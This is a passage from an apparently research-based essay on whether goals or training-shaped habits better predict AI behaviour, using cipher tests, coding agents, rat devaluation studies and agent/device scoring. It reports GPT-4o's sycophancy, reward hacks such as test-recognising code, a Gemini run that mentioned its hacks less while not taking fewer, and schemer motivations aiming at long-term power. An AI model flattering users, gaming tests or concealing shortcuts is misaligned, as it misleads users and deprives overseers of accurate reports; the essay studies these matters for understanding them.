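Sorting numbers provides a useful control for the alphabetical sorting result. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order, but writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%, so it had no general difficulty with reversing an order. It remains unclear why GPT-4 did better with shift ciphers of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which is by far the most common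 shift cipher in the public text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's data may contain a different mix of documents.

GPT-4's goal doesn't explain why a shift of 2 was so much harder for it than a shift of 1 or 3. Most people's first explanation would be that GPT-4 was trying to solve the task, which predicts right answers, with perhaps a few slips on long messages or large shifts. But in each row of the table, the model has the same goal in both versions, and the procedure for achieving it is the same or nearly so, so neither can account for the gap. We could add that GPT-4 was less capable with a shift of 2, which is true, but we would be predicting that from the training data, and the goal would add nothing to the prediction.

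A more careful goal-based explanation fits some of the results better. Someone who is unsure of their decoding, and believes that messages usually make sense, would also be inclined to write "own" for "owl". McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make this mistake. When *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gave random strings in cipher to QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, both repeatedly wrote out similar doubts about their decodings because the results were not sensible English. QwQ-32B often reached its length limit before giving an answer.

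But this belief about messages does not explain the effect of the shift, since the researchers told GPT-4 which shift to use and gave it an example. It also does not explain some of the wildest errors. Given ordinary sentences with a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy. A person who tried and failed to decode a message would know that they had failed. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just got wrong, it rated every one 1 out of 10. The formula above fits these errors well. A model that has learned little about a cipher has only a vague P(input | output), so its answer depends mostly on P(output), which is higher for famous quotations than for most other sentences.

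### Models that reason and use tools

The same group also tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gaps between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The tasks may have become too easy to reveal a gap, so the researchers made some harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the second letters.

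*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) makes a similar comparison using programming languages. It tested five models from early 2026 on 80 short problems, to be solved in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages. Python has at least 340 times as many public code repositories as any of these, so the teleological approach would predict this result. It is weaker evidence than the Pig Latin result, though, because the obscure languages' inventors made them difficult on purpose. *BrainBench* (2026) avoids that problem by using everyday questions to which the usual answer is wrong. For example, the usual answer for a short trip is to walk, but a trip to a nearby car wash requires bringing the car. Models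 averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this one.

But the prediction fails badly for models that can use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run code while working on the same 80 problems. GPT-5.4, which had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, now solved 98.8%, mostly by writing Python programs that print Brainfuck programs. When they forbade this and made it write Brainfuck itself, it solved 29 of the 80 (36%).

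Here, assuming that the system is trying to solve the task gives the better prediction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Brainfuck program by hand, saw it fail the hidden tests, and then wrote a Python generator whose output passed. We would expect this from a system that picks whichever method it believes will produce a passing program. The training data still explains why the generator helps, since it replaces a rare task, writing Brainfuck, with a common one, writing Python. But a forecast based on the rarity of Brainfuck would have been wrong by more than 90 percentage points. Describing the training more fully would partly fix this. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues left out all training after next-word prediction, but they later concluded from the o1 results that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation that developers applied. For a coding agent, this includes any practice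 at running and correcting programs.

### Two faults traced to the training signal

Developers also use functional explanations after something has gone wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the reward used in reinforcement learning. That reward is a sum of several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

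A made-up example shows how this can change behaviour while every signal stays accurate. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours honesty. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.68 overall and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, saying it believes the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

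The account also explains why the company missed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings. These users liked it, but we would expect a model trained on thumbs-up ratings to do well on them whether or not it had become worse. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled whether they were right. The explanation came after the event, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, a test that would have shown how much the signal contributed.

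In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it took. As long as shortcuts still earn reward, taking them silently scores higher than taking fewer, so the functional explanation predicts that the model will mention shortcuts less often but won't take fewer of them.

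Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run, once the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, although the run was small and did not produce a released model.

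A trained habit of leaving certain words out of the model's reasoning accounts for all the published figures. If the model were hiding its shortcuts, choosing not to mention them so that nobody would find out, it should also disguise them in the code itself, or keep quiet about them in settings where no penalty had ever applied. The figures do not cover either case.

### Carrying out adaptations

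In both cases, the fact that training rewarded a behaviour does not show that the model wants reward. Evolutionary psychologists make a similar point about natural selection. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it gives animals appetites and habits that used to have this effect, and animals follow them even when they no longer do. McCoy and colleagues give the example of the human taste for fatty food, which was useful when such food was scarce and is harmful now that doughnuts and ice cream are easy to get. Somebody who predicted people's diets by asking what would maximise their number of descendants would therefore often be wrong.

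The AI researcher Alex Turner made the corresponding argument about reinforcement learning in a 2022 forum post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, whether or not they refer to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) borrows Turner's example of a robot with a circuit that makes it grab any trash it sees near the centre of its view. Training strengthened this circuit because grabbing trash earned reward. If the engineers start rewarding something else, the circuit will keep the robot grabbing trash until further training weakens it. A robot that sought reward would switch as soon as it learned of the change.

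Predicting a system's behaviour from its training means working out which habits training would have strengthened, and then what those habits would lead it to do in the new situation. The result can differ from a prediction based on what would earn the most reward now. If ChatGPT's users had all grown tired of flattery a day after the April update and begun to press thumbs-down, a model with a habit of flattering would have kept flattering them until OpenAI retrained it.

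The principle does not rule out reward-seeking. Some people try to have as many descendants as they can, and a network that has read about its own training could similarly come to aim at reward. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen that aim, because the resulting actions would score well.

### Traits that nothing selected

A functional explanation can also go wrong by finding a purpose where there is none. The best-known statement of this objection is a 1979 paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. They used the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where the arches meet beneath the dome. Setting a dome on arches always creates spandrels, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect put them there for that purpose. Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues made up an adaptive story for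 every trait and replaced each story that failed with another. McCoy and colleagues cite the paper as a reason not to expect their approach to explain everything about language models.

Some of GPT-4's errors look like by-products in this sense. Asked to decode a sentence about a decision and the political climate, it answered, "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." The word "decryption" probably came from the instructions, which had mentioned ciphers. The general likelihood of the words cannot explain the error, because "decryption" is much rarer than "decision". In ordinary text, a passage that mentions ciphers tends to keep mentioning them, so a habit of staying on topic lowers the loss. Nothing in training favoured talk of decryption in a decoded message, which was a by-product of that habit.

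A trait can also come from a different stage of training than an investigator assumes. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind expected reinforcement learning to account for many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models, but found that most of these traits seem to come from next-word training together with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. Where it does hold, explaining such a trait by what the reward favoured would be the kind of story that Gould and Lewontin objected to, even if it fitted the trait well.

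Researchers can guard against such stories by finding a condition in which the supposed cause is absent. McCoy and colleagues did this with sorting numbers, where the frequencies were about equal and the gap in accuracy disappeared. Google did the same with a run that had no visible chain of reasoning.

### Several motivations, one training record

Even a correct and complete account of what training favoured may fit several motivations equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris analyse this with a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second network that grades the work. They call any computation in the agent that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. Arrows lead from the pattern's actions to the tests passed and to the grade, from these to the reward,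 and from the reward to the pattern's influence on behaviour after release. More arrows lead from that influence to its possible effects, such as long-term power.

Estimating how strongly training favours a pattern means working out what the pattern would do and how that would affect its influence after release. Suppose that a task has ten tests and one of them is faulty, so that only a wrong output will pass it. A pattern that aims at correct code passes nine tests, while one that aims at passing tests passes all ten by producing the wrong output for the faulty one. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the second aim over the one the developers intended. Training can also favour a pattern that aims at something that does not itself increase the pattern's influence. For example, a pattern that aimed for a high number in the log file that records the reward would be favoured as long as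 its best way to raise that number was to pass the tests. If it could edit the log instead, doing so would gain it no influence.

Three classes of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or something just before it in the chain of causes, such as reward. Schemers want something further along that chain, which influence would help them get, so they earn reward as a means to it. Kludges are collections of narrower aims and habits that together happen to earn full reward. For example, "make the tests pass" and "write what the grading network likes" would together be enough. All three classes behave alike in training, but they should behave differently elsewhere. To tell some of them apart, developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, credibly offering the AI high reward for doing something harmful or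 useless when it knows that accepting may count against its release.

| Motivation | Offered reward for something harmful | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker that wants reward | Accepts | Unclear; it may act as though training might still be going on |
| Fitness-seeker that wants influence | Declines, to protect its chance of release | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| Schemer | Declines, for the same reason | Tries to gain long-term power |
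| Kludge | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Depends on the habits; possibly much as in training |

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem loosely to Bayesian inference, and the comparison makes clear what the training record can contribute:

P(motivation | training) ∝ P(motivation) × (how strongly training favours it)

If training favours two motivations equally, their relative odds afterwards are the same as before. Somebody who thought a kludge three times as likely as a reward-seeker before looking at the rewards should still think so afterwards. The answer then depends on the first factor, and the arguments about it conflict and give no numerical estimates. One general aim may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also many possible long-term aims, and nearly all of them would make a schemer. But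 specific habits are quicker to compute than plans, which favours kludges. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs some computation like "seek reward only while it serves the long-term aim". If that condition never makes a difference in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

A model could also end up with the intended motivation, even though a flawed reward puts it at a disadvantage. Training rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the optimum. A model may finish reinforcement learning without trying a certain shortcut, so reward never strengthens it. The order of events also matters. If an agent is penalised early on for a crude version of a shortcut, it may never discover a subtle version that would have been rewarded, and a graph of one typical task cannot represent this. Developers also test a model before release and change the training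 if they dislike what they find, which selects against motivations that the tests expose and in favour of any that they miss. A commenter on the post objected that it leaves out reflection, meaning that a capable AI might reconsider its own aims.

Any behaviour can also be described as a kludge after the fact. Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation so broadly that "close every bracket" counts as one, and they acknowledge that this definition lets one describe any behaviour as a collection of motivations, one for each situation, to do exactly what the system did there. Like the beliefs and desires of Dennett's lectern, such a collection fits everything already observed but predicts nothing new. A kludge yields predictions only if one names its habits and the conditions that trigger them before seeing how the system behaves.

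## Stating a goal-based explanation and scoring it against a rival

A goal, like a collection of habits, has to be specified before one watches the system. Otherwise, one can make almost anything a coding agent does fit a seemingly definite claim such as "The agent wants the tests to pass." If the agent deletes a failing test, one can say it did so to get a clean result. If it gives up, one can say it must have thought the task impossible.

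### What a testable version specifies

A goal-based explanation has to specify the outcome narrowly enough to rule something out. "The test program reports no failures" and "the code does what the customer asked" are usually true together, but only an agent that seeks the clean test report has a reason to delete a failing test.

The explanation also has to include what the agent believes about its options, because the same goal leads to different actions under different beliefs. An agent that seeks a clean report will repair the program if it believes the test files are locked, and may change the tests if it believes they are not. These beliefs need separate evidence, such as the files the agent has opened or its answers to questions about the set-up, because otherwise one can excuse every failed prediction by inventing a belief.

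A goal-based explanation should also say how rational the agent is, meaning roughly how far ahead it plans and how often it slips. A version of Dennett's chess program that looks six moves ahead has the same goal as one that looks twenty ahead, but the two will play differently. If the explanation sets no limit on slips, any move that doesn't fit the goal can be excused as a slip. Once all this is written down, it is easy to add an observation that would refute the explanation, such as the agent spending hours getting the tests to pass after learning that nobody will ever run them.

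Psychologists who study animals use a shorter list of criteria. *GOALIATH* summarises a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who asked for evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). *Hierarchical Action Control* describes matching tests in which experimenters change what the action causes or what the result is worth. An action is goal-directed if it responds to both changes. This standard is stricter than Butlin's, which depends on how the system learned.

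A goal-based explanation is distinctive in predicting that the system will find new means to the same end when the old means stop working. Suppose a coding agent always runs its tests with one command, and an engineer removes that command. If the agent was acting out of habit, it should keep issuing the command and getting the same error message. It should look for another way to run the tests, perhaps by writing a short script, if its goal is to pass them.

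The new means should be one that training is unlikely to have rewarded. Missing commands are common in software work, so an agent may have practised looking for substitutes until it became a habit. Claude Opus 4.6's switch from handwritten Brainfuck to a Python generator looks like a new means to an old end, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how often training rewarded that kind of switch.

Failing to find a new means is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and the study began with standard capability tests. In the example, the engineer could first ask the agent to write a script that runs the tests. If the agent can do so on request but never does when the command is missing, the goal-based explanation becomes doubtful.

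### Making the outcome worthless

Blocking the usual means mainly tests whether the system has learned which actions lead to which outcomes. Outcome devaluation tests whether the outcome is its goal, by leaving the means available and making the outcome less desirable. The classic version is an experiment on rats.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, by pairing that food with an injection that made the rats ill. A control group acquired an aversion to the other food instead. When all the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

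The lever had to deliver no food during the test. If pressing had still produced the food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing leads to something nasty, and even a habit would have faded. Without the food, they could only combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control group was needed because illness might make any rat press less. Later tests showed that the control rats' aversion to the free food was about as strong as the other group's aversion to the food from the lever, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

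Rats with much more practice, however, keep pressing the lever for a food they would refuse if offered it. Adams discovered that overtraining makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation in this way, and many later studies confirmed it, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts. The usual interpretation, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, is that the surroundings have come to trigger the response directly, without any thought of the food. Both kinds of rat press a lever and eat what comes out, so an observer who saw only the training sessions might well attribute the same goal to both.

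The amount of training does not by itself determine whether a rat's action is habitual or goal-directed. Dickinson argued that the difference depends on whether the animal still experiences a correlation between how it performs and what it gets. A rat that presses at a steady rate and receives food at a steady rate no longer sees that pressing makes a difference. Bouton's laboratory found habits after about 360 rewarded presses in one procedure but none after about 1,054 in another, where a 30-second tone signalled that food was available and only half of the tones led to food. When every tone led to food, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is predictable, and reports that a change of setting or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

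An animal may also keep pressing for reasons other than habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats fell ill once after earning sugar solution. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. The others apparently had not yet learned that they disliked it. In the paper's own first experiment, rats had to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the reward was paired with illness once, they performed the second action less often but the first as often as before.

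Not knowing what an action produces can have the same effect. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who kept responding for outcomes after being told the outcomes were worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response produced which outcome, so they may have had weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. Overtraining has also proved a poor way to create habits in people, since one group's five attempts in healthy volunteers failed.

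### What the test would look like for an AI

The earlier game shows what devaluation would reveal in an artificial learner. The first room offers 1 point, and a lever behind the door is worth 10. After plenty of training, a simple learner's value estimates settle at 10 for the lever and 9 for the door, because the discount is 0.9.

Now the engineers place the learner directly in the second room and let it pull the lever, which no longer gives a reward. Its estimate for the lever falls to 0, but its estimate for the door stays at 9 because it only corrects the estimate for a move it has just made. (DQN also relearns from stored moves, so the engineers would have to switch that off.) Back in the first room, with learning turned off, the learner compares 9 with 1 and goes through the door to a lever that gives nothing, much as the overtrained rat keeps pressing. A learner that stored where the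 door leads separately from the lever's reward would calculate the door's value as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and take the 1 point instead.

Researchers call these model-free and model-based control, and *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how they have served as formal counterparts of habit and goal-direction. It also points out that the devaluation test can't distinguish a planner from a learner that uses a successor representation. Such a learner stores which situations tend to follow each action, but not the individual steps, and combines that with up-to-date values. To tell the two apart, engineers would have to change the route, for example by moving the lever room behind a different door. So neither spoiling the outcome nor blocking the means is enough alone.

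Schulz and Scheuber describe the full procedure for a language model. Engineers use reward to train two identical copies of an agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one briefly and the other at length. Then they devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. They test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training keeps giving the trained responses, despite having learned which response earns which outcome, that points to a habit. If both copies keep giving them and neither has learned much about the outcomes, weak goal-directed control is the better explanation.

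Unlike rats, language models have learned from text about habits and may imitate what it describes. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose another control, a copy of the model that receives a written account of the training in its prompt but not the training itself. If that copy shows the same pattern, the test cannot distinguish an effect of the training from an effect of the written account.

A more everyday version would need two outcomes, like the rats' two foods. Suppose training has rewarded an office agent for putting a weekly sales report in a manager's folder and for closing customer tickets. One copy of the agent learns that nobody reads the report any more, and another learns that the tickets are duplicates and need no answer. Nobody mentions either task again, and the engineers count how often each copy does each one. If the first copy keeps producing reports as often as the second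 does, that counts against the claim that it produces them to keep the manager informed, but not against the claim that it wants a file in the folder. This is another reason to name the outcome narrowly. The engineers should also ask each copy what it has learned about the reports, since it may not have registered the change, like the rats that had not tasted the sugar again. And they should count the early steps separately, because an agent might stop filing the report but keep collecting the figures for it.

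Researchers have simulated devaluation in small reinforcement-learning models of rats, but Schulz and Scheuber only propose their version, and nobody seems to have published the full test on a language-model agent. Two experiments come close. In one, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed an agent in a grid world with a key and a door. Removing the door made the key useless, but the key still influenced the agent's moves. That resembles the overtrained rat's behaviour, although a model might also infer that a key in a game has some use.

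*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models tasks such as writing an essay, summarising a grant proposal or translating from Chinese, and attached a consequence to success, such as lives saved in a particular country. Each prompt had a counterpart that differed only in the consequence, and judges who could not see the consequences compared the two pieces of work. If a model works in order to bring about outcomes, it should write better for the one it prefers. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. This is evidence against explaining the quality of their work by the stated consequences, but it is not very strong, because a model that always does its best cannot try harder for an outcome it prefers.

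### Scoring an agent against a device

Devaluation requires control over the system's rewards, or at least over its beliefs, but an investigator often has only a record of its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to compare two explanations of such a record by how probable each makes it. The paper describes a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve.

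The test world is a small maze with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon at fixed places. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the observer has to judge whether it is heading for a balloon or only reacting to what is in front of it.

No single device stands for all devices, so Orseau and colleagues average over many. If device d has prior weight w(d), and the weights add up to 1, then the device mixture gives the observed moves y, in view of the inputs x, the probability

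M_d = Σ w(d) · P(y | x, d)

In the maze, a device's response depends only on its context, which is the kind of cell in front of it together with its last move. In each context it has some fixed but unknown chance of making each of the four moves, and the calculation treats every set of chances as equally likely at the start. Averaging over them gives a simple rule. If a context has come up n times, and a certain move followed k times, the probability of that move next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). The device mixture thus starts at 1/4 and grows more confident each time a response repeats. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record gives

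M_d = Π over contexts c of [ 3! · Π over moves i of T(c,i)! / (T(c) + 3)! ]

where T(c) is the number of times context c came up and T(c,i) the number of times move i followed it.

If a ten-step record has the same context and the same response at every step, the mixture gives it a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or about 0.0035. If it instead has five contexts that each come up twice, with the same response both times, each context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 0.1, and the record's probability is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The second record is less probable because the device needs a separate rule for every context.

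For the agent, the computer first solves the maze for each balloon, finding the best move from every cell. The agent is not perfectly rational. It makes the best move with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. If T⁺ of the T moves were best for a given goal, and every step had exactly one best move, then

P(y | goal, ε) = (1 − ε)^T⁺ · (ε/3)^(T − T⁺)

Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, which gives

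P(y | goal) = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ of the T moves were the best ones. The agent mixture M_g is the average of this quantity over the goals. With four goals, each has a weight of 1/4.

If all ten moves were best for one balloon, P(y | goal) is 1/11, and a quarter of that is about 0.023. This leaves out the other three balloons, which could only raise the total. If only five of the ten moves were best for that balloon, the result is 1/4 × (1/3)⁵ ÷ (11 × 252), or about 0.00000037.

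Bayes' rule then turns the two scores into a probability. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds, so

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

| Ten-step record | Agent | Device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten moves best for one goal; one context, always the same response | 0.023 | 0.0035 | 6.5 to 1 for the agent |
| All ten moves best for one goal; five contexts, each met twice with the same response | 0.023 | 0.00001 | About 2,300 to 1 for the agent |
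| Five of ten moves best for one goal; one context, always the same response | 0.00000037 | 0.0035 | About 9,400 to 1 for the device |

A goal-based explanation gains the most support when the behaviour is varied but every part of it serves one end. The third record could still support the agent explanation if one of the other balloons fitted the moves much better.

### Balloons, walls and changes of mind

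Orseau and colleagues report their scores as negative log likelihoods, −ln M, the same kind of quantity as the training loss. A difference of d between two scores means odds of e^d to 1 in favor of the explanation with the lower score.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
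| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon took almost twice as long as necessary, but it favours the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the route is hard to follow by only reacting to the cell in front. So a system can be quite irrational and still be easier to predict from its goal than from its reactions.

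The other two kinds of behaviour need more care. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" already covers what the wall-follower does, though Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say that it wants to avoid walls. Their agent mixture did not include a goal of avoiding walls, so the table shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. For the random mover, the device explanation gets a probability of 92%, but giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation. A high probability for one explanation means only that it did better than its rival, which may have been useless. It is therefore worth including a uniform guess in any such comparison.

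In a further run, the triangle sets off towards the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. A single target balloon doesn't explain this path well. The agent mixture's best score is 92.1, against 64.5 for the device, so the device is favored by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allow the agent to change its goal on the way, its score drops to 30.3 and the agent is favored by about 700 trillion to one.

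People do change their minds, and here the second goal seems right. But adding goals can also rescue a failing explanation, because with enough changes of goal, any path through the maze can be explained as a series of rational steps towards one goal or another.

The calculation limits this by adding a penalty for each change of goal. At step t the agent switches goals with a probability of only 1/(t + 1), and the new goal is one of four, so a switch at step 20 adds ln 21 + ln 4, or about 4.4, to the score. Predicting a move with near certainty instead of guessing lowers the score by at most ln 4, or about 1.4, so a new goal has to predict at least four moves in a row to offset its penalty. Informal explanations rarely include such a penalty. Someone who says that a chatbot wanted to please the user, then to be accurate, then to end the conversation, has used three goals to explain three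 replies and has predicted none of them.

### What the score depends on

We can explain a system by its function, as well as by treating it as an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues set this design stance aside in a footnote, so their method as it stands does not score functional explanations. This is a serious omission for trained systems, because the rival to a goal is usually a habit that training reinforced, and an observer may already know a good deal about such habits.

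The paper's definition of an agent is also wider than this subject usually needs. One of its examples is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which maps a board position directly to a move and plays strongly without search. "It wants to win at Go" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights, so the network counts as agent-like. But it would probably fail a devaluation test, because if the players agreed that the smaller territory would win, the network would presumably keep playing for the larger one. A high agent score in familiar situations shows that a goal summarises the behaviour well, but it doesn't show whether the system chooses its moves in order to achieve that goal.

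The results also depend on the priors. In the first of the ten-step records, "keep going" and "head for the balloon" both predict every move, yet the agent leads by 6.5 to 1. If the triangle went on like this for a hundred steps, the lead would grow to about 440 to 1, with no new evidence that it cared about the balloon. This happens because the two mixtures treat errors differently. After n correct moves, the device mixture gives another correct move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), while the agent that fits gives it (n + 1)/(n + 2). If neither were allowed any errors, both would score 1/4 and tie. The results also depend on how many goals are listed. If a hundred possible goals shared the weight and only one fitted, the agent's score on the ten-step record would fall to 0.0009, and the device would lead by nearly 4 to 1.

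Orseau and colleagues consider a more general choice, weighting every description by its length, so that one of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. A device description can then include a general-purpose planner and a goal, so no agent description can outscore the device descriptions by more than the penalty for the planner's length. A prior that also penalises computing time avoids this, but everything may then start to look like an agent, because agents' planning goes unpenalised. They suggest penalising goals twice as heavily, with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This may work, but the observer chooses that penalty and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

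*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that if the observer can choose both a system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings, true or false, then every system behaves optimally for some combination of the two. If the system always does the same thing in the same circumstances, its behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination. The proof uses a trivial case, in which the system believes that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. An observer could attribute that belief even to Dennett's lectern. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that this calls into question whether the method of Orseau and colleagues can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents.

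The theorem is compatible with the maze results, because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals and gave the agent a correct map, which excludes the trivial case. But it does show that the triangle's moves would not be enough to reach a verdict without these restrictions. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot determine which of the permitted goals and beliefs is better or more natural, and suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute. For a trained system, restrictions can also come from another source.

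### Taking the priors from the training record

Orseau and colleagues mention that a prior could reflect the observer's background knowledge. For an AI system, much of that knowledge is in the record of what training rewarded, and an investigator can include it in the prior before looking at the behaviour.

An investigator can weight each goal by its share of the rewards in training. Suppose that 85% of the rewards came from magenta balloons and 5% from each of the other colours. Ten perfect moves towards the magenta balloon then score 0.077 for the agent instead of 0.023, while ten perfect moves towards the green one score only 0.0045. A goal unconnected to anything that training rewarded, such as wanting to do exactly what one does, would start with almost no weight.

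The record can also shift the starting odds between agent and device:

odds after = odds before × M_g / M_d

If training only ever rewarded moves for their immediate result, the system had little occasion to learn what leads to what, and the investigator might start at 20 to 1 against an agent. After seeing the straight walk in a single context, the investigator would still favour the device by about 3 to 1. After seeing the record with five contexts, they would favour the agent by more than 100 to 1, so strong evidence can overcome a sceptical start. These figures are illustrative, and there is no established way to turn a training record into odds. Fixing the starting odds in advance at least prevents the investigator from adjusting them to suit the result.

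The record is most useful for scoring a functional explanation against a goal-based one. The investigator lists the response that training rewarded in each context and allows a single error rate for departures from the list. If five contexts each came up twice and all ten moves match the list, this explanation scores 1/11, or about 0.091. The ordinary device mixture scored 0.00001 on the same moves, because each response had to be inferred from the behaviour. An agent whose goal also comes from the record scores 0.091 too, because no weight has to be shared among balloons. The two explanations should tie here, since in familiar conditions the rewarded responses are the ones that lead to the balloon.

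To break the tie, the investigator has to put the system in a situation where the two explanations predict different moves. Suppose an engineer blocks the usual route, and the triangle makes five more moves. Each is the best move for reaching the balloon by a detour, and none is on the list. The agent explanation has now matched all fifteen moves and scores 1/16. The list has matched ten and scores about 0.00000009. The odds are therefore about 730,000 to 1 in favour of the agent explanation. Five moves have such a large effect because the first ten had already shown that errors were rare.

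The figure holds only if the list was complete. If training included blocked routes, it may have rewarded a rule such as "turn left at an obstacle and follow the wall", which could produce the same detour. The investigator should look for such rules before the test. Adding one afterwards to fit the result should count against the habit explanation, just as changing the goal counts against the goal-based one.

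## Testing both explanations outside the training conditions

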